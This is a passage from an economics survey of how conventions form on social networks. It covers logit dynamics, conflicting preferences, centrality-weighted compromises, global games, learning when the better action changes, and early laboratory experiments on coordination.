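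For 101 people, the wait is 84 periods, compared with the earlier figure of 10⁵². The higher error rate explains only part of the difference, because the wait would still be about 10²⁵ periods if people erred 5% of the time whatever the others did. The rest comes from how logit agents respond to each other. They choose A more often as more people play it, even below the threshold, so early mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

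### Arriving and staying

A network that is slow to reach a convention may be very stable once it gets there. In *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos calculate the long-run probability that all agents play the risk-dominant action at once, when the agents follow a logit rule and add up payoffs over neighbours. This probability rises with β and with each link added between two agents. On networks where everyone has K neighbours, it also rises with K.

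For 100 people with a threshold of 2/5, a precision β of about 17 guarantees full agreement 90% of the time if everyone has four neighbours, and about 7 is enough if everyone has ten. This bound depends only on β × K, where K is the number of neighbours. More neighbours help in the bound only because payoffs add up across neighbours, so a mistake loses more. If people averaged their payoffs instead, the guarantee would be the same for any K.

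Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos find that a fixed number of links works best when spread evenly. Among the networks they compared with 14 agents and 42 links, the one where everyone had six neighbours did better than the irregular ones. They prove that an even spread is best for small β. This is also plausible for large β, because most disturbances to a population on A are single mistakes, and people with few neighbours make these most often. For large networks they claim the result for every β, but their proof treats the potential as normally distributed, which fails when β is not small. With four neighbours each, a threshold of 2/5 and β = 5, the approximation gives full agreement a probability greater than one.

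In this model, agreement is therefore most reliable when everyone is linked to everyone, but it also takes longest to arrive. The next table compares the two extremes at a threshold of 2/5 and an initial error rate of 5%. Payoffs are averaged over neighbours so that the error rate is the same on both.

| | Circle, two neighbours each | Everyone linked |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a majority on A, 101 people | Under 23 periods | About 84 periods |
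| Average wait for a majority on A, 1,001 people | Under 23 periods | About 2 million periods |
| Average share on A in the long run, 101 people | 96% | 99% |
| Share of time with all 101 people on A | 11% | 28% |

The fully linked population stays closer to A because a person who plays B by mistake is only one of everyone else's hundred neighbours. On the circle, she is one of only two people each neighbour sees, and a neighbour who revises while she is playing B copies her about a third of the time.

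The definition of arrival also matters more as populations grow. Montanari and Saberi measure the time until everyone plays A at once, Young measures the time until nearly everyone does, and Kreindler and Young measure the time until half do. On a circle of 10,000 people with the error rate in the table, half play A within 23 periods on average, and 96% play it in the long run. All 10,000 play A at once less than 10⁻⁹⁰ of the time.

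## Agents who differ in preferences or information

People who want to use the same program as their friends may still disagree about which program is better. Suppose some agents earn Δ more from A and the others earn Δ more from B, while everybody earns τ for each matching neighbour. If the whole population plays A, those who prefer A have no reason to move. A dissenter, who prefers B, earns τd from her d matching neighbours if she stays and Δ if she leaves alone, so she stays if

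- τd ≥ Δ

All-A is therefore an equilibrium exactly when every agent who prefers B has at least Δ/τ neighbours, and all-B is one when the same holds for every agent who prefers A. A convention can survive any number of agents who prefer the alternative if each has enough neighbours, but a single one with fewer than Δ/τ will deviate from it.

Everyone playing her favourite action is an equilibrium if no agent has over Δ/τ more neighbours who prefer the other action than neighbours who share her preference. If everyone prefers A, each member of a group playing B needs at least Δ/τ more neighbours inside the group than outside to stay with B. Differing preferences thus lower the required margin by 2Δ/τ neighbours, which makes local conventions easier to sustain.

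### A network of six

Four people who prefer A form a clique. Tess, who prefers B, is linked to two of them. Uma, who also prefers B, is linked only to Tess. With Δ = 1, the equilibria are as follows, apart from ties at exactly 1.

| Weight τ | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Everyone on her favourite |
| From 1/3 to 1 | Everyone on her favourite, all-B |
| Above 1 | All-A, all-B |

All-B needs a weight of at least 1/3 because two of the clique members have only three neighbours. All-A needs a weight of at least 1 because Uma has only one neighbour. All-B is therefore easier to sustain, even though four people prefer A and only two prefer B.

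At τ = 0.8, the six people earn 18.4 in total if all play A and 17.2 if each plays her favourite. All-A is still not an equilibrium, because Uma gains 0.2 by switching to B. Tess then has two neighbours playing A and one playing B, so she would earn 1.6 from A and 1.8 from B, and she switches too. Neither considers how much her neighbours lose when she switches.

The potential from the analysis of mistakes still works if we add Δ for each agent who plays her favourite action. It is 6 + 7τ when everyone plays her favourite, 4 + 9τ for all-A and 2 + 9τ for all-B. Agents who follow the logit rule with rare mistakes therefore play their favourites nearly all the time when τ is below 1 and all-A when it is above 1. All-B can last for a long time, but it is never the long-run outcome.

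### Two groups in one population

*Competing conventions* (Neary, 2012) studies two groups with opposite preferences in a population where everyone interacts with everyone. *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) uses a version of this game in the laboratory. In that version, a player gets v for matching on her favourite action, 1 − v for matching on the other action, and nothing for a mismatch, where v is between 1/2 and 1. Her payoff is the average over all other players. A player who deviates alone from a uniform convention gets nothing, so both uniform conventions are always equilibria.

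For the split to be an equilibrium as well, a member of a group of n people in a population of N must prefer matching her n − 1 fellows to matching the N − n others. This requires (n − 1)v ≥ (N − n)(1 − v), or

- v ≥ (N − n)/(N − 1)

The larger group always meets this condition, because the right-hand side is at most 1/2 for that group. The smaller group meets it only if its preferences are strong enough, and Neary shows that the split is then an equilibrium. Among 20 people, v must be at least 0.58 for a smaller group of 9 and at least 0.84 for a smaller group of 4.

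In one of Lim and Neary's cases, eleven people prefer A with v = 0.57 and nine prefer B with v = 0.67. If all mistakes are equally likely, it takes seven to move the population from all-A to the split, where each group plays its preferred action, and nine to move it there from all-B. Moving from the split to either uniform convention takes two. All-B is therefore the long-run convention, although most people prefer A. If v were 0.9 for both groups, two mistakes would be enough to leave either uniform convention, while leaving the split would take at least seven, so each group would keep playing its preferred action.

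Neary proves that members of the same group always act alike in the long run, and that a group is never worse off when it becomes larger or adapts faster relative to the other. Rozzi (2021), in *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition*, lets people give up some payoff to learn which group their opponent belongs to, so that they can choose a separate action for each group instead of one for everybody.

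### Conflicting preferences on networks

In *Heterogeneous network games*, Hernández, Muñoz-Herrera and Sánchez (2011) put the two kinds of agent on a network. An agent's payoff is h × (1 + the number of matching neighbours) from the action she likes and l × (1 + the same number) from the other, where l < h < 2l. An agent with d neighbours takes the action she likes if at least (ld − (h − l))/(h + l) of them do. This threshold includes both material advantages from the earlier derivation, the one an agent gets once and the one that grows with her number of neighbours. Because h < 2l, an agent with at least one neighbour conforms when everyone else takes the action she dislikes.

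They call an equilibrium satisfactory if all agents take the action they like and frustrated otherwise, and they test each equilibrium by letting two neighbours switch by mistake at the same time. They conclude that uniform equilibria are by far the least stable and that mistakes mostly lead to frustrated mixtures. They reach this conclusion by listing which changes are possible, without working out how often they occur. If everyone plays A and two linked dissenters err together, a dissenter with d neighbours earns ld by going back to A and 2h by staying on B. Since h is less than 2l, both go back if they have at least four neighbours. Only dissenters with fewer neighbours can upset a uniform convention this way.

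Simulations of the same model often give uniform outcomes. *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences* (Mazzoli and Sánchez, 2017) runs it on random networks of 100 agents who play best responses. More links led to more uniform outcomes. When 60% of agents liked one action and h was close to l, the minority took that action too. When h was close to 2l, many in the minority kept to the action they liked. For agents with many neighbours, the minority should stop switching at about h = 1.5l, because someone in the minority sees roughly 60% of her neighbours on the other action and switches only if that share is above h/(h + l).

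In *Network effects on coordination in asymmetric games*, Broere, Buskens and colleagues (2017) varied the type of network. They generated 3,000 networks of 20 agents, with ten agents preferring each action, and redrew the preferences 100 times on each network. Matching a neighbour gave a payoff of 1 on the agent's preferred action and 0.9 on the other. Each agent started with her preferred action and moved gradually towards her best response.

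- On random networks, and on networks where newcomers link to agents who already have many links, most runs ended with everyone on one action.
- On clustered networks, with links mostly between close neighbours on a ring, uniform outcomes were rare. The correlation between mixed outcomes and a measure of how far the network divides into communities was 0.49.
- Within each community, agents almost always took the same action.

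Agents ended up choosing their favourite option 64% of the time. Having an even number of neighbours raised this by about 16 percentage points. With these payoffs, an agent keeps her favourite if at least 47.4% of her neighbours choose it, so she needs two neighbours to choose it whether she has three or four. The advantage of an even number shrinks as agents have more neighbours.

At a payoff of 0.9, preferences do little more than break ties and set the starting pattern, so these results are better evidence of how clusters keep different starting actions than of the effects of strong disagreement. When Broere and colleagues lowered the payoff to 0.5, agents gave up their preferred actions less often, but communities still mostly agreed.

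### When everyone's preferences are slightly different

Preferences usually vary by degree, and some people will stick to an action whatever their friends do. In *Fuzzy Conventions*, Pęski (2021) gives each agent a random, permanent payoff shock, independent of everyone else's. The network payoff depends on the share of neighbours who choose each action. In a typical equilibrium, which Pęski calls fuzzy, some people choose each action.

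The main tool is a function P(x), the probability that an agent prefers A when a share x of her neighbours play it. In a large population where everyone interacts, x is an equilibrium if P(x) = x. Suppose 10% of people always choose A, 30% always choose B, and the other 60% choose A if at least 45% of their neighbours do. If fewer than 45% of people play A, only the committed 10% choose it. If at least 45% do, the flexible 60% also choose it, for a total of 70%, so 10% and 70% are both equilibria.

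The possible outcomes on other networks depend on how people are connected. Pęski's results cover large networks in which no single neighbour matters much to anyone.

- In a population made up of many separate, fully linked groups, some groups can be at 10% and others at 70%, so the overall share on A can be anything between the two.
- On no network can the share be noticeably below 10% or above 70%, provided agents' numbers of neighbours are not too unequal.
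- Every network has an equilibrium close to one particular share, which Pęski calls random-utility-dominant. On some networks, including a suitable two-dimensional grid, it is the only one.

The random-utility-dominant share is the value of x that maximises the integral of y − P⁻¹(y) from 0 to x. In the example, P⁻¹(y) is 0.45 for every y between 0.1 and 0.7, and y averages 0.4 over that range. The integral therefore falls by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 between the equilibria at 10% and 70%, so the 10% equilibrium is dominant.

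The grid shows why the average of the two shares matters. Suppose 70% of people on one side of a straight border play A and 10% on the other side do. Someone at the border has half her neighbours on each side, so she sees 40% playing A. The flexible people there need 45%, so they choose B, and the border moves into the region where 70% play A. A is the risk-dominant action for these flexible people, since their threshold is below 1/2, but B spreads because there are three times as many committed B players as committed A players. Without shocks, the rule reduces to ordinary risk dominance.

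In a large enough population, some patch will by chance consist almost entirely of people committed to B, and B can spread from there. On a line, a long enough stretch of people committed to A blocks the spread completely, but on a grid B can spread around them, so Pęski's proof needs at least two dimensions.

Stochastic stability also favours one outcome, but it relies on temporary mistakes, whereas Pęski's shocks are permanent features of people. Pęski's result concerns which equilibria exist, so it doesn't depend on a rare run of mistakes. It doesn't cover networks in which people have only a few neighbours. Pęski suspects, but does not prove, that it would still hold if neighbours had somewhat similar tastes.

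### Choosing from a continuous scale

Many conventions concern a quantity, such as how late guests may arrive or how much to tip. People can then compromise, which they cannot do between two incompatible programs. Let agent i choose a number aᵢ. She has an ideal point yᵢ and puts a weight w on matching others, which she divides among her neighbours in shares γᵢⱼ that add up to 1. Her payoff is

- −(1 − w)(aᵢ − yᵢ)² − w × (the sum over neighbours j of γᵢⱼ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²)

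Setting the derivative with respect to aᵢ to zero gives (1 − w)(aᵢ − yᵢ) + w(aᵢ − the weighted average of her neighbours' actions) = 0. Her best response is therefore a weighted average:

- aᵢ = (1 − w)yᵢ + w × (the sum over j of γᵢⱼaⱼ)

If w is 1, everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number. If w is less than 1, there is only one equilibrium, and its actions draw together as w approaches 1. By the formula, the agent with the highest action is above her neighbours' average by (1 − w)/w times the distance between her ideal point and her action. This gap vanishes as w approaches 1, and none of her neighbours is above her, so each of them must be close to her. The same argument applies to their neighbours and, in a connected network, eventually to everybody. Agents who choose on a continuous scale therefore cannot stay divided when the weight on matching is high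 enough, unlike the two cliques that keep to different programs.

### Whose ideal point wins

Golub and Morris (2020) show in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* that the common action is an average of the agents' ideal points, weighted by eigenvector centrality. The centralities add up to 1. Each agent's centrality is the sum of the other agents' centralities, each multiplied by the share of attention that agent gives her, so she is more central when central agents care more about matching her.

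The result follows from multiplying each agent's best response by her centrality and adding them all up. By the definition of centrality, the part that comes from neighbours' actions equals w times the centrality-weighted average of all actions. The weighted average of the actions therefore equals the weighted average of the ideal points, whatever w is. As w approaches 1 and all actions become equal, the common action must be that average.

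Suppose Dan and Finn each care only about matching Eve, while Eve puts weight 3/4 on matching Dan and 1/4 on matching Finn. Eve's centrality is 1/2, Dan's is 3/8 and Finn's is 1/8. If their ideal points are 0 for Dan, 4 for Eve and 8 for Finn, the common action is 3/8 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 = 3.

| Weight on others (w) | Dan | Eve | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 5.67 |
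| 0.9 | 2.75 | 3.05 | 3.55 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 3.01 | 3.05 |

The plain average of the ideal points is 4, and Finn does worse than he would at that average because Eve gives him little weight. If the three stood in a cycle and each cared only about the next, their centralities would be equal and they would settle on 4.

The count form and the share form differ here too. Shimono and Tamura (2025), in *Laplacian Eigenvector Centrality*, study the count form, in which an agent loses τ(aᵢ − aⱼ)² for each neighbour. Her best response is (yᵢ + the sum of τaⱼ)/(1 + τd), where yᵢ is her ideal point and d is her number of neighbours. When the best-response conditions are summed over all agents, the two ends of each link cancel, so the sum of the actions equals the sum of the ideal points. As τ grows, every action approaches the plain average of the ideal points, whatever the network. Agents with many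 neighbours get no extra weight in this average, because each neighbour influences them as strongly as they influence that neighbour.

In a star network with ten leaves, the centre might have an ideal point of 11 and each leaf an ideal point of 0. With a heavy weight on matching, everyone ends at 1 in the count form, but at 5.5 in the share form because the centre has half of the total centrality.

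### When nobody is sure of the best action

Golub and Morris focus on agents who all want to match the same unknown quantity y but have different information about it. Each agent replaces yᵢ with her expectation of y and her neighbours' actions with her expectations of them. She therefore has to consider what her neighbours expect, what they think their own neighbours expect, and so on.

Suppose y is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and each person gets a private signal that is right 99% of the time. Someone with a high signal expects y to be 9.9. She expects a neighbour's expectation to be slightly lower, about 9.71, because the neighbour's signal may have been wrong. Each further step of reasoning about others shrinks the distance from 5 by 4%, so little of it remains after fifty steps. She chooses 8.6 if she puts a weight of 0.9 on others, 6.0 if the weight is 0.99, and 5.1 if it is 0.999.

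In the limit, everyone chooses 5 whatever the true value is, although almost everyone knows it. Golub and Morris prove more generally that when people start from the same beliefs, the convention is what they expected before they received any signals, regardless of the network or the quality of the signals. If the true value were common knowledge, everyone would choose it.

When people start with different beliefs about y but agree on how likely each combination of signals is, centrality matters again, and the convention is the centrality-weighted average of their initial expectations. If they instead agree on what each signal would mean, and one person's signals are much less precise than everyone else's, the convention comes close to her initial expectation, even if her signals are quite precise in absolute terms. The others' signals nearly settle what they believe, so their initial opinions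 hardly matter, whereas hers still matters. Golub and Morris call this the tyranny of the least-informed. These results assume that people's wish to match others is overwhelming, and the figures above suggest that it has to be very strong when signals are good.

### Groups that adopt together

Uncertainty has a different effect when there are only two actions. *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion* (Leister, Zenou and Zhou, 2021) models agents who each choose whether to adopt a technology. An agent's payoff from adopting is her own valuation v, plus an unknown common value θ, plus φ for each neighbour who adopts. Her payoff from not adopting is zero. There would usually be several equilibria if everyone knew θ. When each agent instead gets a slightly noisy private signal of θ, there is one equilibrium in the limit as the noise disappears, in which each agent adopts when her signal is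 above some cutoff.

Leister and colleagues show that the network divides into coordination sets, connected groups whose members all have the same cutoff. This follows from agents' beliefs at the cutoff. If two linked agents have the same cutoff, the probabilities they assign to each other's adopting sum to 1. In a group with L internal links, the members' expected numbers of adopting neighbours within the group therefore sum to L. If all members have the same valuation, the group's cutoff for v + θ is −φ times its number of internal links per member. The group with the most links per member adopts most readily. Members of other groups count their links to it in full, because at their own cutoffs they are sure that it will adopt.

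The earlier example had a clique of five and one extra agent. With φ = 1 and v = 0, the clique has ten links, or two per member, so it adopts when θ is above −2. The extra agent has one link to the clique and adopts when θ is above −1. If θ were known, the clique could adopt in equilibrium at any value above −4, or stay out at any value below 0.

Everyone has the same cutoff exactly when the network is balanced, meaning that no group within it has more links per agent than the whole. A star is balanced, and so are the two cliques joined by one link, because 21 links among ten agents give 2.1 per agent, against 2 for either clique alone. In the share form, all agents with the same valuation adopt together on every network.

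A small rise in one agent's valuation lowers the cutoff equally for everyone in her coordination set and for no one else. If the host in the example valued the technology by 0.5 more, the whole clique's cutoff would fall by 0.1, while the extra agent's would not change. A planner with a small subsidy therefore has to choose the right set, but can pay any agent in it with the same effect.

The same reasoning applies to the choice between A and B, where a neighbour on B makes B more attractive. Suppose the advantage of A, Δ, is the same for all agents, but they are slightly unsure of its value. If they all share a cutoff, the network payoffs of A and B balance across the whole population, so the cutoff is Δ = 0. Any smaller group would need a larger Δ to go first, because its outside neighbours would still be on B. Everyone therefore chooses A whenever it is better, on every connected network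 and at any τ, and a split never occurs. The logit rule favours the same convention in the long run. But these agents choose once, simultaneously, and with no established habits, unlike people who can already see that their friends use B.

### Which networks let neighbours trust their signals

Private signals can also prevent coordination, even when people share them widely. In Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, the state of the world is good or bad with equal probability. A safe action pays nothing. A risky action pays a gain if the state is good and all of an agent's neighbours also take it, and otherwise costs her a loss. She takes the risk if she thinks the probability of success is at least

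- q = loss/(gain + loss)

Each person gets a signal about the state that is right with probability p, and before acting she sees the signals of everyone within r steps of her in the network. When r is large, everyone is almost certain of the state.

On an infinite line, this certainty is not enough. If q is greater than p, nobody ever takes the risk, however large r is. Someone far away will see only bad signals and so play safe. Her neighbour sees all but one of those signals, and thinks the unseen one is bad too with probability at least 1 − p. If it is, the person beyond her plays safe. Her chance of success is therefore at most p, which is less than q, so she plays safe as well. The same reasoning applies to the next person along the line. After 2r + 1 steps, it reaches someone who shares no signals with the first, and she plays safe whatever she has seen. With p = 0.9 and a loss ten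 times the gain, q is 0.909, so a person could see 2,001 signals, all of them good, and still play safe.

On a two-dimensional grid, a neighbour sees 2r + 1 signals that an agent does not. If r is 50, this is 101 signals. The agent can't predict any one of them, but she can be fairly sure that about 90% are good if the state is good. Rospuskova and colleagues prove that for every q below 1, people on the grid can coordinate on the risky action in the good state with a probability that approaches 1 as r grows. Seeing many good signals is not quite enough to justify the risk, because an agent also has to expect that her neighbours will be confident, that they will expect their neighbours to be confident, and so on. In the proof, she therefore takes the risk only if good signals are common enough in every large region that she and some group of others can all see.

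A spreads from a few adopters most easily on the line, but the line is the worst network for this kind of coordination. A companion paper by Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz finds that when the actions are equally good and people only have to agree on one, as with the side of the road to drive on, they can coordinate more efficiently on the line than on the grid.

In the risky game, a single path can stop everyone in the network from taking the risk. If each person on the path sees at most m signals that the one before her does not, and the path is long enough for its ends to share no signals, nobody in the network takes the risk once q exceeds 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. A grid with a long line of people attached would fail for this reason. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the risky action fails if even one neighbour stays out. If people needed only most of their neighbours to join, they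 could ignore a single reluctant contact, and the failure might stay on the line. Rospuskova and colleagues leave open what happens on networks that have neither such a path nor the grid's wide margins between neighbours' views.

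## When the better action changes over time

So far, A has always been the better action, so a population in which everyone plays A has had nothing left to learn. In practice, many advantages are temporary. A messaging program can fall behind when its rival is updated, and if everyone uses that program, nobody is in a position to notice. Acemoglu and colleagues designed their model to work out what a population loses by having a single convention when the better action changes.

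### Shocks, trembles and two kinds of link

The material gap between the two actions stays at 1, but payoff shocks arrive at random, λ of them per unit of time on average. After each shock either action is equally likely to be the better one, so half the shocks change nothing. Since A can no longer stand for the better action, "the right action" here means whichever one is currently better. Agents do not see the shocks. They make mistakes, or trembles, at rate ε for the whole population, where ε is much smaller than λ. In each tremble, a randomly chosen agent takes the opposite of the action she intended and so learns its payoff.

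Strong links, as before, carry the matching payoff and show people at once what their neighbours do and earn. Weak links, the occasional contacts Granovetter wrote about in the 1970s, carry no matching payoff and pass on news only from time to time. Weak links between people who are acting differently become active one at a time, at a total rate of γ across the society. When one does, the two people learn each other's action and payoff. The link is then inactive for an average time of 1/φ before it can pass on news again.

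### Why nobody checks

Suppose a woman learns that her program is the right one. After a time t without further news, the probability that no shock has occurred is e^(−λt), and in that case she is still right. If there has been a shock, the chances are even. Her belief that she is right is therefore

- e^(−λt) + (1 − e^(−λt))/2 = 1/2 + e^(−λt)/2

With λ = 1, this probability is 68% after one unit of time and 52% after three. It keeps falling towards one half but never goes below it. Hearing nothing is also slight evidence that her program is better, because she might have heard if somebody further away had found the other one better.

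A player who has had no news uses the same program as all her strong neighbours, since she would have had news as soon as one of them differed. Both parts of her payoff therefore favour staying, even when she thinks the probability that her program is the better one is barely above one half. She switches only when news reaches her, which requires a tremble, an active weak link, or a strong neighbour who has just switched.

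### The cost of a single convention

Suppose all links are strong and τ is at most 1/d_max, the range in which, as shown earlier, linked agents always act alike. The third theorem of Acemoglu and colleagues then limits the long-run average share of agents on the right action to

- 1/2 + ε/(2(λ + ε))

After each shock, the common action is right with probability 1/2, whatever happened before. If it is wrong, only a tremble can expose the mistake, and a tremble comes before the next shock with probability ε/(λ + ε). The right action then spreads along the strong links at once, and everybody switches. For λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 1/2 + 0.01/2.02, or 50.5%, compared with 50% from tossing a coin. The right action changes about a hundred times for every time the population switches. If τ is 1/d_min or more, the share is exactly 50%, because everyone keeps their starting action.

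This result depends on ε being the tremble rate for the whole population, so in the model a large population makes no more mistakes in total than a small one. If each of 1,000 connected agents trembled at a rate of 0.01, there would be ten trembles per unit of time, and the same formula would give 95%. The theorem therefore describes societies in which hardly anyone ever tries the other action. A large population fits this description only if its members are very careful or very conformist.

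Splitting the population into separate groups does not help by itself. If two groups use different programs, one group is always using the better program, but the other group never learns this.

### Islands and weak links

Weak links between groups can spread news of which action is now better. Suppose the population is divided into k equal-sized islands of strongly linked agents, with some islands on each action. Weak links become active at rate γ, each time moving one more island to the better action, and shocks arrive at rate λ. Just after a shock, half the population is on the better action on average. About γ/λ islands switch to it before the next shock, so the share rises to about 1/2 + γ/(λk). With 100 islands, λ = 1 and γ = 10, this is 60%.

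Weak links help only when added to other links. Acemoglu and colleagues show that two people joined by a weak link do slightly worse than two joined by a strong one, because news takes longer to pass between them. But when there are many cliques, weak links between them do better than strong ones if the weak links become active often enough.

Equal islands waste much of the news, since each message reaches only a hundredth of the population. The best arrangement puts nearly everyone on one island. Acemoglu and colleagues call it a star, but its centre is a large strongly linked core, not a single person as in the earlier examples. Each leaf is one person with a weak link to the core and no strong links. When the core is wrong, any leaf on the right action can inform it, and one message is enough for everybody there. As long as some leaves with usable links differ from the core, the core is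 on the right action for a share of the time equal to

- 1/2 + γ/(2(λ + γ))

This is the formula for a single convention with γ in place of ε. It gives 95% when λ = 1 and γ = 10.

Their fourth theorem shows that some star does at least as well as any other network with the same number of agents, in the limit where trembles become very rare and weak links either recover at once or never recover.

- Each message moves exactly one island to the right action, so the number of islands on the right action follows the same random process however large the islands are and however the weak links connect them.
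- Moving people to the island that is most often right therefore raises the average. Continuing in this way leaves one large core, while every other island has one member.
- Among networks of this kind, the core learns soonest if it is at one end of every weak link.

### How the leaves run out

The weak links also carry information to the leaves. While the core is on the right action, any leaf on the wrong action switches when it receives a message, and eventually every leaf agrees with the core. The society then has one convention again, and only a tremble can reveal the next change.

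The time this takes is easy to calculate if links recover at once. Let uᵢ be the expected time until everyone agrees when i of the k islands are on the wrong action. Messages arrive at rate γ and shocks that change the right action at rate λ/2, so

- (γ + λ/2)uᵢ = 1 + γuᵢ₋₁ + (λ/2)uₖ₋ᵢ

When we add these equations for i from 1 to k − 1, the terms for shocks cancel, which leaves an expected time of (k − 1)/γ after a tremble has put a single island on the right action. Once everyone agrees, the next useful tremble takes about 2/ε to arrive, because a tremble creates disagreement only while the common action is wrong. For λ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 10, if nearly everybody is in the core, the figures are:

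| Leaves | Average spell with both actions in use | Average spell with one action | Core on the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 202 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 202 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 202 | 88% |

A hundred leaves are therefore hardly better than none. If ε shrinks while the number of leaves stays fixed, even the best star's performance falls back towards 50%.

The weak links' resting period changes this if it is long compared with the time between shocks. A leaf that has just heard from the core then keeps the action it learned even as the better action changes several times. When only a few leaves are on one action, most of their links are resting, so they convert slowly. The many leaves on the other action have plenty of usable links, so they convert quickly whenever the minority's action is better. A small minority therefore tends to grow, and the society seldom becomes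 uniform. The resting period must still be short enough for the core to find a usable link when it needs one.

The second half of the theorem shows that, when the better action changes over time, the share of agents choosing it approaches 1 if φ is much smaller than λ, λ is much smaller than γ, and the numbers of leaves and agents both grow without limit while leaves become a vanishing fraction of the population. In the proof, γ grows in proportion to the square root of the number of leaves, and φ shrinks in inverse proportion to its fourth root. With 10,000 leaves and λ = 1, that suggests γ = 100 and φ = 0.1, and the core would be right about 99% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that the star is best under one set of conditions and nearly perfect under another.

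The average includes only who is taking the right action, not the matching payoff. This omission matters little for society as a whole when leaves are rare, but it matters to the leaves. A leaf has nobody to match and, when there are many leaves, is right only about half the time. Someone with four close contacts and τ = 0.2 would lose 0.8 in matching payoff by becoming a leaf, more than perfect knowledge of the right action could be worth to her.

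### Agents who care about the future

Agents who care only about their current payoff have no use for what an experiment would teach them. The fifth theorem asks whether patience changes this. Agents now choose once per unit of time on average and value a payoff one choice ahead at δ times its size. All the earlier results still hold, and nobody experiments, if

- δ < τd_min/(2 + τd_max)

The proof considers an agent whose belief is 1/2, where experimenting is most attractive. If she stays with her neighbours, she gets at least 1/2 + τd_min now. If she tries the other action, she gets 1/2 now and at most 1 + τd_max at each later choice. A heavier weight on matching discourages experimenting because she loses the whole matching payoff while trying the other action. The information would reach everyone strongly connected to her, but she doesn't count their gain.

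The proof by Acemoglu and colleagues does not support their remark that the bound can come close to 1 when τ is large. The proof's inequality gives δ < τd_min/(1 + τd_max + τd_min), which never exceeds 1/2. The published bound equals this one when τd_min is 1 and is too high when τd_min is larger. The conclusion may still hold for large τ, because an agent who would go back to matching her neighbours anyway learns nothing she can use, but everyone then keeps their starting action for ever. When τ is at most 1/d_max, news does spread, but the bound is at most 1/3, so it covers only very impatient agents.

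The bound is also more conservative than necessary. With four neighbours each and τ = 0.2, it is 0.29. Knowing the right action raises an agent's expected material payoff by at most 1/2 at each later choice, and this gain shrinks as further shocks become likely. If shocks come as often as choices (λ = 1), the total gain is at most 1/2 however patient she is, but she loses 0.8 by experimenting, so she would never do it. Patient agents are more likely to experiment when shocks are rare or when they have few neighbours.

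### What the results rest on

The belief argument works only if the two actions are equally likely to be right after a shock. Suppose instead that X is right after 80% of shocks, and that everyone has just learned that Y is better. The belief in Y drifts towards 20% and falls below one half after about 0.98 units of time if λ = 1. With no weight on matching, everybody then switches back to X without receiving any news. If τd is above 0.6, the eventual expected gain from X, they stay with Y.

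A single observed payoff also shows which action is better, because the gap is always 1 and everybody knows it. If payoffs were noisy, one leaf's experience would be weak evidence, and the core might need reports from several leaves or might follow a mistaken one. News also crosses the core instantly, however many steps it travels, but this is guaranteed only if τ is at most 1/d_max. If every core member has a strong link to every other, that limit shrinks towards zero as the core grows, so members of a large core must have few strong links each.

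The assumption that everyone has the same preferences probably does the most to make a single convention look bad. In the previous section, people with strong tastes or few neighbours kept to their favourite action whatever others did. Such people would act as permanent leaves, showing their contacts the current payoff of the unpopular action. Acemoglu and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

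### Learning without a wish to match

Other models reach related conclusions for agents who gain nothing from matching. *Action Volatility in a Changing World* (Huang, 2022) uses one from Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith in which people act in turn. Each person sees all earlier actions and gets a private signal about which action is right. People often ignore their signals and copy earlier actions, but those actions become weaker evidence over time, so copying always ends and people start using their signals again. Huang proves that actions in this model change more often than the right action does, the opposite of what happens with only strong links. If the right action changes once in 100 periods and signals are right 80% of the time, people switch at least once every 44 periods on average. The difference arises because private signals keep giving people new information, which agents with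 only strong links have to get from trembles.

Private signals do not always prevent a frozen convention. *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (Lévy, Pęski and Vieille, 2024) studies people who see a few randomly chosen actions from the previous period before deciding whether to pay for a signal. Suppose people see two actions, copy them if they agree, and otherwise follow a signal that is right 80% of the time. While an action is rare, the share of people taking it grows by 60% in each period when it is right and shrinks by 60% in each period when it is wrong. It takes about two good periods to make up for one bad one, but the two are equally common, so the rare action dies out permanently. The convention would then give no information about which action is right, so copying it cannot be an equilibrium. Even people who see two identical actions must sometimes use their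 own signals, which limits how much anyone can gain from watching others. If the right action never changed, seeing two actions would be enough for everyone to end up right.

Diversity also helps in *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2018), where people estimate a number that drifts over time. In one example, news outlets know the number from two days ago and have private signals about yesterday's value, and a reader sees only the outlets' estimates. If all outlets put the same weight on their signals, each estimate mixes the two values in the same proportion, and the reader cannot separate them however many outlets she follows. Suppose the number was 5 two days ago and 10 yesterday, and some outlets put a weight of 0.8 on their signals while others put 0.4. The two groups then report 9 and 7 on average, and a reader who knows the weights can recover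 yesterday's value by calculating 1.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 7 = 10. Dasaratha and colleagues find that when everyone's signals are equally precise, learning falls short on every network, and that differences in people's network positions are a poor substitute for differences in their signals.

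## What experiments show

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the network and the payoffs, but the subjects choose in their own way. Experiments can therefore test both the assumption behind most of the models, that people respond to what their neighbours are doing now, and the models' predictions about the outcome.

### Circles and grids

In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000) had students at the University of Karlsruhe play the following game for 20 rounds. Each student chose one action for all her neighbours and earned the average of the resulting payoffs in the table, with 100 points worth one German mark.

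| | Neighbour plays A | Neighbour plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Student plays A | 80 | 60 |
| Student plays B | 10 | 90 |

B is payoff-dominant. A is risk-dominant because it is the better choice once 30% of a student's neighbours play it. In the share form, the material gap is 20 and the weight is 50. The students knew the payoffs and how many neighbours they had, but not the size or shape of the network. After each round they saw how many neighbours had chosen each action. Eight populations played on each network.

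| Network | People | Neighbours each | A choices over 20 rounds | Populations that ever reached all-A | Populations that ever reached all-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 3 | 2 | 12% | 1 | 8 |
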